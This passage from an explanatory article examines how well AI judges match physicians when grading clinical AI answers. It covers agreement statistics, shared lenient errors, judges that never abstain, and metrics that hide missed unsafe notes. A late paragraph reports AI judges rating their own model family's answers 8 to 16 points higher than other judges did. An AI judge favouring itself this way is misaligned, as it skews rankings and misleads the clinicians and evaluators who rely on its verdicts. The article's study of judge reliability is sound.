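| 2 of 4 | 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 0 of 4 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

When all four judges approved a response, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time. In the chest X-ray study, by comparison, new radiologists agreed with at least 96% of a five-person panel's unanimous votes, although the question in that study was easier to answer consistently.

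The 74% figure partly reflects disagreement between the clinicians. The published rates imply that the more lenient clinician approved 35 responses and the stricter one approved 24 of those, or 69%. Approval from four AI judges therefore predicted the stricter clinician's approval about as well as approval from one colleague did. That is useful, but four independent votes should provide much more information.

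The judges also usually erred in the same direction. Compared with the majority vote of the two clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, the four judges were too lenient 54 times and too strict 11 times. A majority vote can't cancel errors that lean the same way. Requiring all four judges to approve helped somewhat. The stricter clinician rejected eight of the responses that passed this test, compared with 16 when two approvals were enough. The best voting rule remains uncertain because there were only 50 responses. Judging how an AI handles missing information may also differ from judging its diagnoses.

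MedQADE also gives little reason to expect that adding more AI judges would improve agreement with physicians much. Philipp and colleagues searched for the combination of AI judges that best matched the physicians. The best group of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose the group using the same answers they tested it on.

### Judges that never abstain

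The median physician in MedQADE abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two AI judges closest to the physicians, could also abstain but gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. Five other AI judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers. The two smallest models abstained on 4% to 6%, with little relation to difficulty.

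The kappas are harder to compare because the calculation leaves out abstentions. The physicians' figure of 0.709 covers only the answers they felt able to judge, while the figure for Gemini 3 Flash includes answers that some physicians declined to judge, so the AI had the harder task in this respect.

An evaluator loses information when a judge never abstains. If three of ten physicians abstain, the evaluator knows that a specialist may need to review the answer. An AI judge that never abstains gives a verdict that looks the same as its verdict on an easy answer. This doesn't prove that the AI judges were overconfident, since they may have had knowledge that individual physicians lacked. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether making the judges abstain more often would remove their errors.

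### Equal agreement, different mistakes

A judge that makes as many mistakes as a clinician may make much more dangerous ones. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 AI-written notes. Five of the 100 notes are unsafe. Judge A passes every note and so misses all five, while judge B catches all five but raises five false alarms. The table adds two more judges, C and D, which review a set with ten unsafe notes.

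| Judge | Unsafe notes caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.64 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0 | 95% | 0.64 |
| D | 10 of 10 | 9 | 91% | 0.64 |

Kappa reveals judge A's poor performance, but it can't distinguish C from D, although C misses half of the unsafe notes and D misses none. Gwet's AC1 doesn't reveal even A's poor performance, because A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.94. An evaluator needs to know how many unsafe answers each judge caught and how many false alarms it raised.

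Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric AI system in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when asked for a simple pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. They also cite a study in which AI judges readily detected added or changed facts in a clinical note but did little better than chance at detecting removed ones. If that weakness extends to lists of diagnoses, an AI judge might detect a far-fetched suggestion but miss that pulmonary embolism had been left out.

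AI judges may also favour particular systems. In MedQADE, four of the five AI judges that rated their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own responses as inappropriately confident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them that way on average. Rouillard and colleagues found no clear favouritism of this kind. Where it exists, though, it can change which AI ranks higher, even if the judge's overall agreement with clinicians is high.

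Reviewing only the answers on which AI judges disagree would miss the errors they share. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also check a random sample of the answers a judge has passed, without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include answers on which the judge and the original clinicians agreed, because both may be wrong.
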